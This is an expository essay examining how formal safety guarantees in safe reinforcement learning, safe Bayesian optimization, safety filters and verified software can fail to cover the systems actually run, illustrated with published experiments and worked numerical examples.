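A vacuous bound can still be useful to researchers. This one shows that the overshoot shrinks to zero as the policy updates get smaller, which is a good reason to limit the size of each update. It also improves on earlier bounds of the same kind. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds "tight", meaning that they are exact when the old and new policies are identical. Readers could easily take the word to mean that the bounds are close to the true values in ordinary use.

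Such a bound becomes a problem when someone cites it as evidence about a trained agent. Liu and colleagues derive a similar bound for their method, CVPO. At the same settings, its added term is about 1,500. They list this bound among the properties that together "ensure" stable training, but a limit fifteen times the worst possible cost cannot explain why training is stable.

Vacuous bounds are easier to spot when the result is a probability. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) design a cost for a robot that must avoid obstacles. They note that, if discounting is negligible, a policy within the cost limit avoids collisions with probability greater than 1 − βT, where T is the number of steps and β is a setting they choose. In one of their tests, T is 50 and β is 0.01, so the formula gives 0.5. In the other, β is 0.05 and the formula gives −1.5. They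 use the formula to motivate their design and don't present it as a result, and it would be a poor basis for any claim about collisions.

### How the methods do in tests

An algorithm can behave well even when the theorem about it is loose. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training, and they report that it nearly satisfied the constraint even without the safety margin.

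Mestres and colleagues also found that CPO did well in a simple two-dimensional navigation problem. They counted a policy as safe if its estimated average cost was within the limit, so a safe policy could still collide with something. By this measure, 99.88% of CPO's policies during training were safe with one kind of robot and 99.72% with another. For a standard alternative, which adjusts a penalty on cost as training proceeds, the figure was between 2% and 85%, depending on the robot and the initial penalty.

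Liu and colleagues got different results on harder tasks, in which simulated robots moved to a series of targets past obstacles, some of them moving. CPO exceeded the limit on these tasks, which they think was probably because of its approximations. Two penalty methods did better, although they have no comparable bound for each update. Together with the results of Mestres and colleagues, these findings seem to show that a theoretical guarantee is a poor predictor of which method will stay within the limit.

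Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0 for CPO and other existing methods, and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO, which aims for zero cost directly. They reported the share of episodes without any violation as well as the average cost:

| Task | Method | Mean cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity (keep below a speed limit) | CPO | 0 | 100% |
| Car Circle (stay inside a boundary) | CPO | 0.98 | 99% |
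| Point Goal (reach a target past hazards) | CPO | 9.3 | 86% |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% |
| Swimmer Velocity (keep below a speed limit) | SB-TRPO | 0.87 | 98% |
| Swimmer Velocity | CUP, another existing method | 0.14 | 90% |

On Point Goal, CPO's average cost of 9.3 would meet the usual limit of 25. But all of that cost comes from the 14% of episodes with a violation, which must therefore average more than 60 each. On Swimmer Velocity, CUP has a lower average cost than the other method, but a violation occurs in five times as many of its episodes, so the choice between them depends on whether total exposure or the number of accidents matters more.

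When Wagner and colleagues raised CPO's limit from 0 to 15, the share of Swimmer Velocity episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%. This is compatible with meeting the new limit, because the algorithm maximises reward and isn't rewarded for staying below the limit.

SB-TRPO also earns more reward than CPO on Point Goal, where CPO's reward is negative, so SB-TRPO's lower safety there is partly a result of doing the task. But in an appendix, Wagner and colleagues call its practical update "provably safe and improving under mild conditions". They prove that a sufficiently small step reduces expected cost, assuming exact knowledge of the slopes. An agent can take many such steps and still violate the constraint in 32% of episodes, as SB-TRPO does on Point Goal.

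Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms on industrial problems such as scheduling power plants, managing stock and blending fuels. CPO kept its cost within a budget of 25 in four of the environments, one fewer than the best method. On fuel blending and two chemical production problems, no method both met the budget and came within 35% of the best possible reward. The researchers attribute this partly to yes-or-no decisions, such as which machine to use, where a tiny change in the agent's output can make a plan impossible.

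The budget of 25 is also harder to interpret here than in a robot task. In the production problems, for example, a cost of 25 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of accidents, because the cost adds up several penalties, including one for the difference between the action the agent proposed and the feasible action the simulator substituted.

Together, these tests suggest that CPO often keeps average cost near its limit on simple tasks but is unreliable on complicated ones. This finding is useful, but it comes from experiments, and the theorem adds almost nothing to it.

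### Every step, every episode, or on average

Researchers use "satisfies the safety constraint" for guarantees that differ enormously in strength. For the robot with 1,000-step episodes, the main ones are:

| Guarantee | Example | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | The robot never enters the forbidden zone | No violation, if the assumptions hold |
| Every episode | No episode includes more than 25 steps in the zone | 25 violating steps in every episode |
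| Average | The mean is at most 25 steps per episode | 1,000 violating steps in 2.5% of episodes |
| High probability | With probability 0.95, an episode has no violation | Any number of violating steps in one episode out of twenty |

A limit on average cost can bound the share of episodes that contain a violation if the limit is lower than the cost of a single violation. In one of the tests by Achiam and colleagues, an episode lasts 15 steps, touching a bomb costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. With discounting taken into account, a policy that meets this limit can touch a bomb in at most about 11% of episodes. With a limit of 25, a policy could touch a bomb in every episode and still meet the limit.

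Liu and colleagues claim more than their results support. In their chart of costs near the end of training, at least three quarters of the values for their method lie below the limit. They conclude that the method satisfies constraints "state-wise, rather than in expectation". But each value is a total cost, and the limit is greater than zero, so a value below it may still include violations. Up to a quarter of the values may also lie above the limit. The chart is good evidence that the method usually stays within the limit, which is a much weaker property than safety in every state.

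High-probability guarantees differ in what the probability covers. For the zero-violation algorithm of Li and colleagues, 1 − δ applies to an entire learning run. For SafeOpt, a method for tuning a system through a series of trials, it is the probability that every trial is safe. Mestres and colleagues prove that, if the agent collects enough episodes before an update, the next policy meets the average limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This covers only a single update, and one of their tests has 1,500. If we add up the chances of failure at each update, a 95% guarantee for the whole run would require a δ of about 0.000017.

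The number of episodes needed grows only slowly as δ shrinks, so a small δ is less demanding than it looks. The theoretical requirement may also be much stricter than necessary. Mestres and colleagues found that even 10 episodes per update kept the share of unsafe policies below 0.4% in their navigation problem.

Small chances of a violation add up over steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, an episode of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of having no violation. A paper that reports "99.9% safety" needs to state whether the figure refers to steps, episodes or policies.

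### What "probably approximately safe" means

Some guarantees come with two small numbers, both of which can make a system sound safer than it is. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) adapts "probably approximately correct", a standard term in learning theory. Its ε and δ are unrelated to those in the CPO bound. "Approximately" refers to ε, a limit on the share of trajectories (complete runs of the agent) that violate the safety constraint. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the stated limit is wrong because of an unlucky sample.

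Suppose a tester runs an agent 1,000 times and sees 100 violations. The true violation rate might be higher than 10%. But if it were 14% or more, the chance of seeing 100 or fewer violations would be less than one in a thousand. The tester can therefore report that the agent is safe up to ε = 0.14, with δ = 0.001.

A δ of one in a million would sound far more impressive, and it would only require raising ε to 0.16. This is because δ describes the strength of the evidence, not the behaviour of the agent. More testing doesn't make the agent safer either. With 1,000 violations in 10,000 runs, the tester could lower ε from 0.14 to 0.11, but only a better policy could bring it much below 0.10. (Even a sample with no violations gives an upper limit above zero.)

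Prashant and Easwaran report a lower limit, ε₁, and an upper limit, ε₂, on the violation rate. They train an agent in the ordinary way, sample 1,000 trajectories and label each one safe or unsafe. They use the labelled trajectories to draw a strict and a lenient boundary around the states that seem safe. They then train the agent further from starting points that tend to lead into the area between the boundaries, where its safety is uncertain, and recalculate the limits.

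With δ = 0.001, this extra training narrowed the range for the probability of a violation from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for a cart balancing a pole. Ordinary training for the same number of additional episodes left the upper limits at 0.45 and 0.43, so the method seems to help a good deal. But the final guarantee still allows violations in up to 18% of the robot's runs and 15% of the cart's. At a rate of 15%, ten independent runs have an 80% chance of including at least one violation.

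The paper's wording makes these numbers easy to misread. Prashant and Easwaran call δ, which is 0.1%, a "confidence", but they mean that they are 99.9% confident in their result. They usually treat ε₁ as a lower limit, but in one of their definitions trajectories violate the constraint with a probability less than ε₁, which would make it an upper limit. ε₂ is the more cautious figure to use.

Both numbers also depend on the sampled trajectories being representative of those the agent will produce in use. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety. If the robot moves to rougher ground, its violation rate can exceed 18% no matter how small δ is.

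## Assumptions that users cannot check

A robot's owner can at least consider whether it will have to cross rougher ground, but other guarantees depend on numbers that hardly anyone could supply for a real machine. The best-studied case is SafeOpt, which tunes a system through a series of trials. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for problems in which a bad trial can break a robot or hurt a patient. Researchers have since used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

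### How SafeOpt decides what to try

Suppose an engineer wants the controller settings with the highest performance score, but no trial may score below a threshold h. The score is an unknown function of the settings, and every measurement of it is noisy. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe, and measure its score.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model gives a best guess μ and an uncertainty σ for the score at every setting. The uncertainty is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.
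3. Compute a lower bound for each setting, μ − βσ, where the multiplier β controls how cautious the method is.
4. Count a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least h.
5. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or might help to extend the safe region, try the one with the most uncertain score. Then go back to step 2.

If h is 5 and some setting has μ = 8 and σ = 1, then β = 2 gives a lower bound of 6 and SafeOpt may try the setting. With β = 4 the lower bound is 4, so SafeOpt leaves it alone. (The original version of step 4 also uses a limit on the score's slope to work outwards from settings already counted as safe. A popular variant relies on the lower bounds alone.)

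The safety theorem for the original version says roughly this:

For any chosen δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, no setting that SafeOpt tries has a true score below the safety threshold h. This holds if the starting settings are safe, the noise has a known size and is rarely extreme, the score's slope has a known limit, the score function's norm is at most a known bound B, and the program computes β from B by a proved formula.

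The norm measures how large and how rough a function is. It depends on the kernel, a formula the user chooses to describe how closely the scores at two settings should be related. Suppose that, relative to its usual level, the score is 1 at one setting and −1 at another. With a common kernel, the norm must be at least 1.4 if the two settings are far apart. If they are so close that the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, the norm must be at least 10, because the function has to drop steeply between them. A function that equals 1 at both of these close settings could have a norm of about 1.

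In the sharpest version of the formula that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) give in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*,

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of kernel similarities between all the settings tried so far. The second term is always positive and grows as trials accumulate, so β must be more than 10 for a function with a norm of 10.

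### Two separate faults

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of had replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, typically a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. This was more practical, because earlier versions of the formula were hard to compute and could make β so large that the method would not test new settings. Two standard deviations is also a familiar range because it contains about 95% of a bell curve, but that figure applies only to a single setting, and only if the true function is a random draw from the model. The theorem needs a band that contains one fixed function at every setting, throughout the run.

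To test how often the band fails with β = 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the true function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. That is close to the maximum possible for that average (about 4,450), so the band must have held almost always for many functions and failed almost always for many others. They describe taking measurements from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, so many of the failures may lie far from any data, where SafeOpt would be slow to go.

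They then ran SafeOpt itself. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included a trial below the safety threshold. The text describes it only as a function they had generated, but their results table gives the same figure as the worst case among 100 functions. The average was 3.95%, which is a fairer summary of the experiment but still a bad rate if a violation means a wrecked machine.

The table also includes runs that use the proved formula with different values of B. The true norm was 10 throughout. Final performance measures how far the score of the best setting found had risen from the threshold (0%) towards the highest possible score (100%).

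| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, proved formula, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, proved formula, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, proved formula, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
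| Lipschitz-only method | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt's first fault is that people run a different program from the one the theorem covers. A programmer can fix this by restoring the theorem's formula. When Fiedler and colleagues used that formula with the correct norm, they saw no violations.

The second fault, which remains even when the program is correct, is that the formula needs B, and nobody knows B for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues knew it only because they had made the functions themselves. They reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number. Computing the norm from a function's values tends to give lower limits, but safety requires an upper limit. The computation also needs exact values, and the engineer has noisy ones. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety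 in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that the norm "at present is impossible to reliably bound using established prior engineering knowledge".

Picking a very large B is not a reliable fix, because doubling B from 10 to 20 more than doubled the share of runs that never got started. Without some idea of the true norm, an engineer also cannot tell whether 20 is large enough to be safe. Trial and error doesn't help either, because the method is meant to avoid unsafe trials from the beginning.

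Fiedler and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so the theorem limits the violation rate to 1% for every function that satisfies its assumptions. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the rate on the worst function was over 13%. The average rate was 0.859%, but an average below 1% doesn't show that the guarantee held for each function, and the engineer's only machine could be the worst case.

Constants chosen by rule of thumb can still be reasonable. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has worked well with them in published applications, and a cautious method without a guarantee may be enough for an engineer if a crash would waste an afternoon rather than harm a patient. The original theorem is not an overclaim either, since it states its assumptions. A paper overclaims when it runs SafeOpt with β = 2 and cites the theorem as the reason its trials were safe.

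### A limit that engineers can judge

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but no longer to decide which settings are safe. That decision depends instead on E, the largest possible measurement error, and L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and a trial measures a score of 5. If E is 1, the true score at that setting is at least 4. If L is 2, the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within a distance of 2 is safe. This reasoning involves no probability. If E and L are correct and the starting settings are safe, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, whatever the kernel, the norm or the value of β. An engineer can therefore adjust β freely to speed up the search.

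In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations, almost always got started and found better settings than SafeOpt. The performance result is informative because the theorem doesn't cover performance. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores properly, and they suspect that it doesn't on some odd functions. The absence of violations is less informative, because they obtained L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, finding the steepest slope and adding 10%. Nobody can do that with a real machine, where evaluating the unsafe part of the grid would mean running the machine at unsafe settings.

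Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that E and L are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reply in their 2025 summary that L can come from physics or from a detailed simulation, and that practitioners must judge case by case whether to believe it.

The reply seems right on this point. An engineer and a colleague can argue, with reasons, about whether a score could drop by more than two points per volt, but they could say little about whether the score's norm exceeds 10. The original SafeOpt already needs a slope limit, so the new method drops the assumption that is hardest to check but requires a firm limit on noise.

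But slopes can be much steeper near the edge of the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a at each step. After 100,000 steps, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. If the score depends on that distance, a slope limit based on experience with stable settings would be too low by a huge factor where the system becomes unstable.

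### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep the norm and estimate it while the machine runs. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, average their norms and add a margin for sampling error. In an example where the true norm was 1, their method accepted any estimate above 5.71 after five measurements and any above 1.71 after 50, so the estimate can become less cautious as data come in.

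Tokmak and colleagues prove that their estimate of the norm is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. They acknowledge that this assumption is false for some functions. The norms of the random functions also depend on a limit that the user sets on their coefficients, and setting this limit is not so different from guessing the norm. When Tokmak and colleagues deliberately set the limit too low, the proved part of the estimate was of little use and the method had to rely on a neural network's prediction of the norm, so the theorem did not explain why the method stayed safe in that test. The theorem also covers only the estimate, and they left a proof that the whole algorithm is safe for later work.

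The 2025 paper supplies that proof. Its method generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm and picks a norm near the top of the list. The crucial assumption is that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that this assumption "implies a sampling oracle", because nobody can draw samples from whatever process produced the real machine.

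The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions, well within what the theorem allows. But these were random functions built in much the same way as the ones used for the estimate, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method would underestimate the norm of a real controller's score.

The guarantee is also less certain than a casual reader might expect. With the values used in all the experiments, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, that every trial in a run is safe, and this bound itself holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee therefore permits an unsafe trial in about one run in nine, even if the assumption is true.

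In practice the method did much better than that. It stayed safe and improved the score on all six simulated control tasks, and it tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when the guess for the norm was low, for instance by crashing a simulated lunar lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the guess was high. These results are a good reason to prefer an estimate to a guess, but the user still doesn't know the norm and still has to choose a kernel. Fiedler and colleagues found that even with the right norm, SafeOpt can violate the threshold when the kernel is suited to functions much smoother than the true one.

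### The same limit in a newer method

The norm assumption is now used well beyond tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to an agent that learns how its environment responds to its actions. The algorithm randomly samples models of the environment that fit what the agent has learned so far, and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real environment, so the policy is probably safe there too.

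The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. Vignola and colleagues state explicitly that individual runs may exceed it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The user has a starting model of the environment, and the norm of its error is at most a known number B.
- At least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every environment that the starting model and B allow.

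Making either of the last two assumptions more likely to hold makes the other less likely. If B is too small, the true environment may fall outside the range that the theorem covers, but if B is too large, the range includes environments so extreme that no policy is safe in all of them. Vignola and colleagues correctly describe their assumptions as standard in the field, but that doesn't help a user choose B.

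Two further regularity conditions require that the starting model and the kernel change gradually from one situation to the next, and that the information available from measurements grows slowly as their number increases. Vignola and colleagues call these conditions mild. This is fair, because the user chooses the kernel, so a mathematician can check it on paper, and because the safety theorem doesn't use either condition. The paper uses them only to prove that the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal policy.

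SafeOpt's first fault also appears in the work of Vignola and colleagues. Their theorem requires a number of models that grows very quickly with B. With two state variables, B = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives more than 37,000, even without a term that would raise the number further. They used 30, to match the amount of computation in an earlier method. For their main simulated tests, they also drew the models in a way they say is "not covered by our theory". On a real remote-controlled car, they used five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process (GP), and they say that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

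All of this is in the appendix. According to the abstract, the approach "enables practical safety guarantees", which a reader could easily take to apply to the car. The simulated tests stayed within their cost limits, and the car also did well under a limit that allowed minor contact with the obstacle. These results are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't cover the programs that were tested.

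### Shields and safety filters

A shield, or safety filter, is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods and sorts them by how they handle unsafe actions. Some replace the action with a safe one, such as braking. Others change it to the nearest safe action, and the rest let the agent choose only from actions that have already passed the check.

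The filter typically computes every state that could result from an action, rounding outwards so as not to miss any. It accepts the action if all those states are safe and each leaves at least one acceptable action for the next step. The filter may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one. If the system starts in a state with an acceptable action, it stays safe at every step, including during training, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost.

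The filter needs a model of the machine and its surroundings to compute the possible outcomes. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, one whose predictions include every safety-relevant behaviour the real system could show. The model can be crude, as long as it predicts too many possible behaviours rather than too few. They state that without such a model, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable.

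Suppose a filter for a car assumes that the brakes can always slow it by at least 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the filter lets it drive on until an obstacle is 25 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes are only half as effective, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle, even though every calculation in the filter was correct. A more cautious braking figure would have prevented the crash, but it would also make the car keep a longer distance on dry roads. A sufficiently cautious model would not let the car drive at all.

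Other road users are harder to model than brakes, because almost any car could be hit by a driver determined to hit it. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers therefore often weaken the specification to "legal or passive safety", which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. This is a sensible property to prove, and probably the best available in traffic, but a passenger who hears that the car is provably safe is unlikely to realise that the claim excludes collisions that are someone else's fault. The modelling problem is far larger in proposals to prove general AI systems safe, since these require a model of the world in which the systems act.

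### Sorting the assumptions

A reader can sort a guarantee's assumptions by how a user would find out whether each one is true. The user can check some before use by reading the code, doing some mathematics or inspecting the machine. Others have to be estimated from data, and the user takes the rest on trust.

| Assumption | Needed by | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program computes β by the proved formula | SafeOpt | Checkable | Anyone with the code can look |
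| The kernel changes gradually | Vignola and colleagues, for near-optimality | Checkable | The user chose the kernel |
| The starting setting is safe | SafeOpt, LoSBO | Usually checkable | The machine has often run at that setting before |
| Measurement errors never exceed E | LoSBO | Estimated | Repeated measurements show typical errors, though a larger one may still come |
| The norm is at most B | Tokmak and colleagues | Estimated | The estimate relies on the true function resembling simulated ones |
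| The norm is at most B | SafeOpt, Vignola and colleagues | On trust | No known way to derive B from engineering knowledge |
| The slope is at most L | SafeOpt, LoSBO | Depends on the machine | Physics sometimes gives a limit, and otherwise it is a guess |
| The model includes everything the system might do | Shields and filters | Largely on trust | One recording can refute it, but no number of recordings can confirm it |

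Whether an assumption can be checked can depend on the user. A manufacturer with a detailed simulator may be able to justify a value of L that a customer would have to take on trust.

Every estimate adds an assumption, usually that the data or simulations resemble the case being studied. An estimate can also be wrong by chance, and the guarantee should include the probability of that. Tokmak and colleagues include it, which is why their probability is 0.891 rather than 0.99. A paper that estimates a limit from data and then treats it as known overstates its certainty.

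Readers can ask how wrong an assumption taken on trust can be before the guarantee fails, and whether anyone would notice. In the experiment with B = 2.5, the assumed norm was too low by a factor of four, yet on average more than 99% of runs had no violation. An engineer who tuned a single machine this way would most likely see nothing go wrong and have no reason to suspect that the theorem didn't apply.

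## When the running system differs from the one that was proved

SafeOpt's users ran a program that differed from the proved one by a single constant, and anyone with the code could have restored the right formula. The differences are harder to see in ordinary software. A verified program depends on a compiler, libraries, an operating system and a processor, all of which the proof simplifies or leaves out. Researchers have tested a few pieces of verified software thoroughly enough to find where this causes problems.

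### Bugs in verified software

A compiler translates the text of a program into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the text is no protection, because the processor runs the faulty instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe three years of looking for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith avoids relying on constructions whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so if two compilers' versions of a program gave different outputs, at least one of the compilers was wrong.

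"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a short function as if 1 were greater than 255.

They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had formally verified that its output behaves as the original program should. Csmith found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code too, but these were in parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover. In all the other compilers, Csmith also found bugs in the middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it run faster. CompCert had no such bugs. Yang and colleagues called this the striking thing about their CompCert results, in a passage that appears in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton. (Lipton had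 co-written the 1979 article arguing that nobody would have grounds to believe proofs about programs.)

This evidence comes from testing, so it has limits too. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, for example, so the tests did not check how CompCert handles them.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern. A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, in this case to keep copies of the same data. Messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any computer can crash at any moment, so the rules by which they coordinate (the protocol) are notoriously hard to implement correctly. The researchers read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs:

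| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols | 0 | |
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could smuggle extra commands into a request |
| The verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | Nothing required the servers to carry out each request exactly once |

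Most of the bugs in the shim layer came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on a single read from the network returning a client's whole request, and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite a newer one, and a single lost message could permanently hide an update from some clients.

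The specification bug in the table is different because even the most careful check of the code would not have exposed it. A verifier would have correctly reported that a system satisfied IronFleet's specification even if that system carried out a duplicated request twice.

Despite these 16 bugs, the proofs seem to have eliminated the bugs they covered, which are also the ones programmers find hardest to avoid. Fonseca and colleagues specifically searched for protocol bugs, in a process that took more than eight months, and found none. When they analysed known bugs in mature unverified systems, they found many at the protocol level.

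The study is small, and the three systems are research prototypes. It also left out bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so its count of 16 does not cover everything that could go wrong.

### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes is correct. For a verified system, Fonseca and colleagues include the specification, the tools that check and build the program, and whatever the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and hardware. If all of these are correct, so is the verified program. If any of them is wrong, the proof may still be valid, but its conclusion may not hold for the running system.

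Most of the trusted base in these three systems was old, widely used software. The bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines that the developers had written to connect it to the verified code, probably because hardly anyone had used those lines, while millions of people use an operating system every day. Testers can therefore concentrate on a small part of the system. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the trusted base, mainly where it meets the verified code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

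The developers of the seL4 kernel also aim their tests at what their proof leaves out. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty C compiler can undermine a proof about C source code, such as seL4's, because the proof does not describe the instructions the compiler produces.

Developers can shrink the trusted base by verifying more of it. If they compile a verified program with a verified compiler, they no longer have to trust the whole compiler. But they still have to trust its unproved parts, which usually include the parser, and its formal description of the C language, which is complicated and easy to get wrong. The trusted base always includes at least a description of what the processor does.

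What a verified system's developers can fairly claim depends on which parts of the system the proof covers. Verdi's implementation of its protocol could accurately be described as verified, but telling a customer that the proof ruled out server crashes would have been an overclaim, because seven bugs outside the verified part could crash the server.

### A verified certifier that issues false certificates

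Tobler and colleagues wrote and formally verified a robustness certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no rounding errors. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, presents images for which the certifier's certificates are false.

The errors come from the network. Neural networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, there is no room for the number that follows 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, so

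2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double precision.

Double precision uses 64 bits and gets this sum right, although it makes the same kind of error with larger numbers.

The specification of Tobler and colleagues' certifier describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers. They state this condition themselves, so they did not overclaim. But a user who knows only that the certifier is formally verified would probably expect its certificates to apply to the network that runs on the computer. A proof checker could not have detected this difference, because the proof is correct for the network in the specification.

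Murray tried three ways of finding false certificates. One, a search over all single-precision inputs, found many, but only at radii of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice. Another, a search at the usual radii restricted to ordinary digital pictures, found none for three normally trained networks. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most pictures pass the certifier's check by a comfortable margin.

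For the third search, Murray played an attacker who can edit the network. The attacker adds a million to every value in the last hidden layer, then subtracts the effect in the next layer. The two edits almost cancel out in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are one sixteenth apart. A value of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125 after the addition and 0.3125 after the subtraction. Errors of this size can change the network's answer.

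The edited network still recognised 98.33% of handwritten digits in a standard test set, down from 98.40%. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 0.3, and at least 24 were false. The same trick, with a somewhat larger constant, produced at least 204 false certificates (2.5%) for a network that classifies clothing and 370 (7.9%) for one trained on CIFAR-10.

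This attack probably poses little risk to someone who trained the network and controls the file, but it does threaten someone who downloaded the network from a stranger. The certifier cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not check rounding errors. Other researchers had already attacked certificates through rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022), for instance, searched for rounding errors that produce adversarial examples within certified radii.

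### How verifiers bound a network's output

The same gap affects verifiers, including those that use interval bound propagation to compute a range for the network's output. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1 and the network computes x − x. The result is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x as if they could differ:

- The lowest possible result is 0 − 1 = −1.
- The highest possible result is 1 − 0 = 1.

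The range from −1 to 1 is sound, because it contains the true answer, but it is very loose. This dependency problem gets worse in a neural network, where one input feeds many neurons and later layers add and subtract their outputs.

Verifiers commonly avoid overly wide ranges in two ways. One is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, so that x − x simplifies to 0 before the verifier puts in numbers. The other is to split the input range into pieces. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the computed range for x − x is −0.5 to 0.5, and the same holds if x lies between 0.5 and 1. With 100 pieces, the range shrinks to between −0.01 and 0.01. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Cutting the range of each of ten inputs in half already produces 1,024 pieces. The most successful verifiers combine both methods, often on graphics processors and with help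 from commercial optimisation software. This makes them fast but also creates many places for bugs.

Verifiers have to round too. A carefully written one rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact mathematical answer. But the deployed network may not output that answer. If part of a network computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a double-precision verifier can correctly prove that the exact result is 1, while the single-precision network outputs 0.

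### Networks that behave differently on different computers

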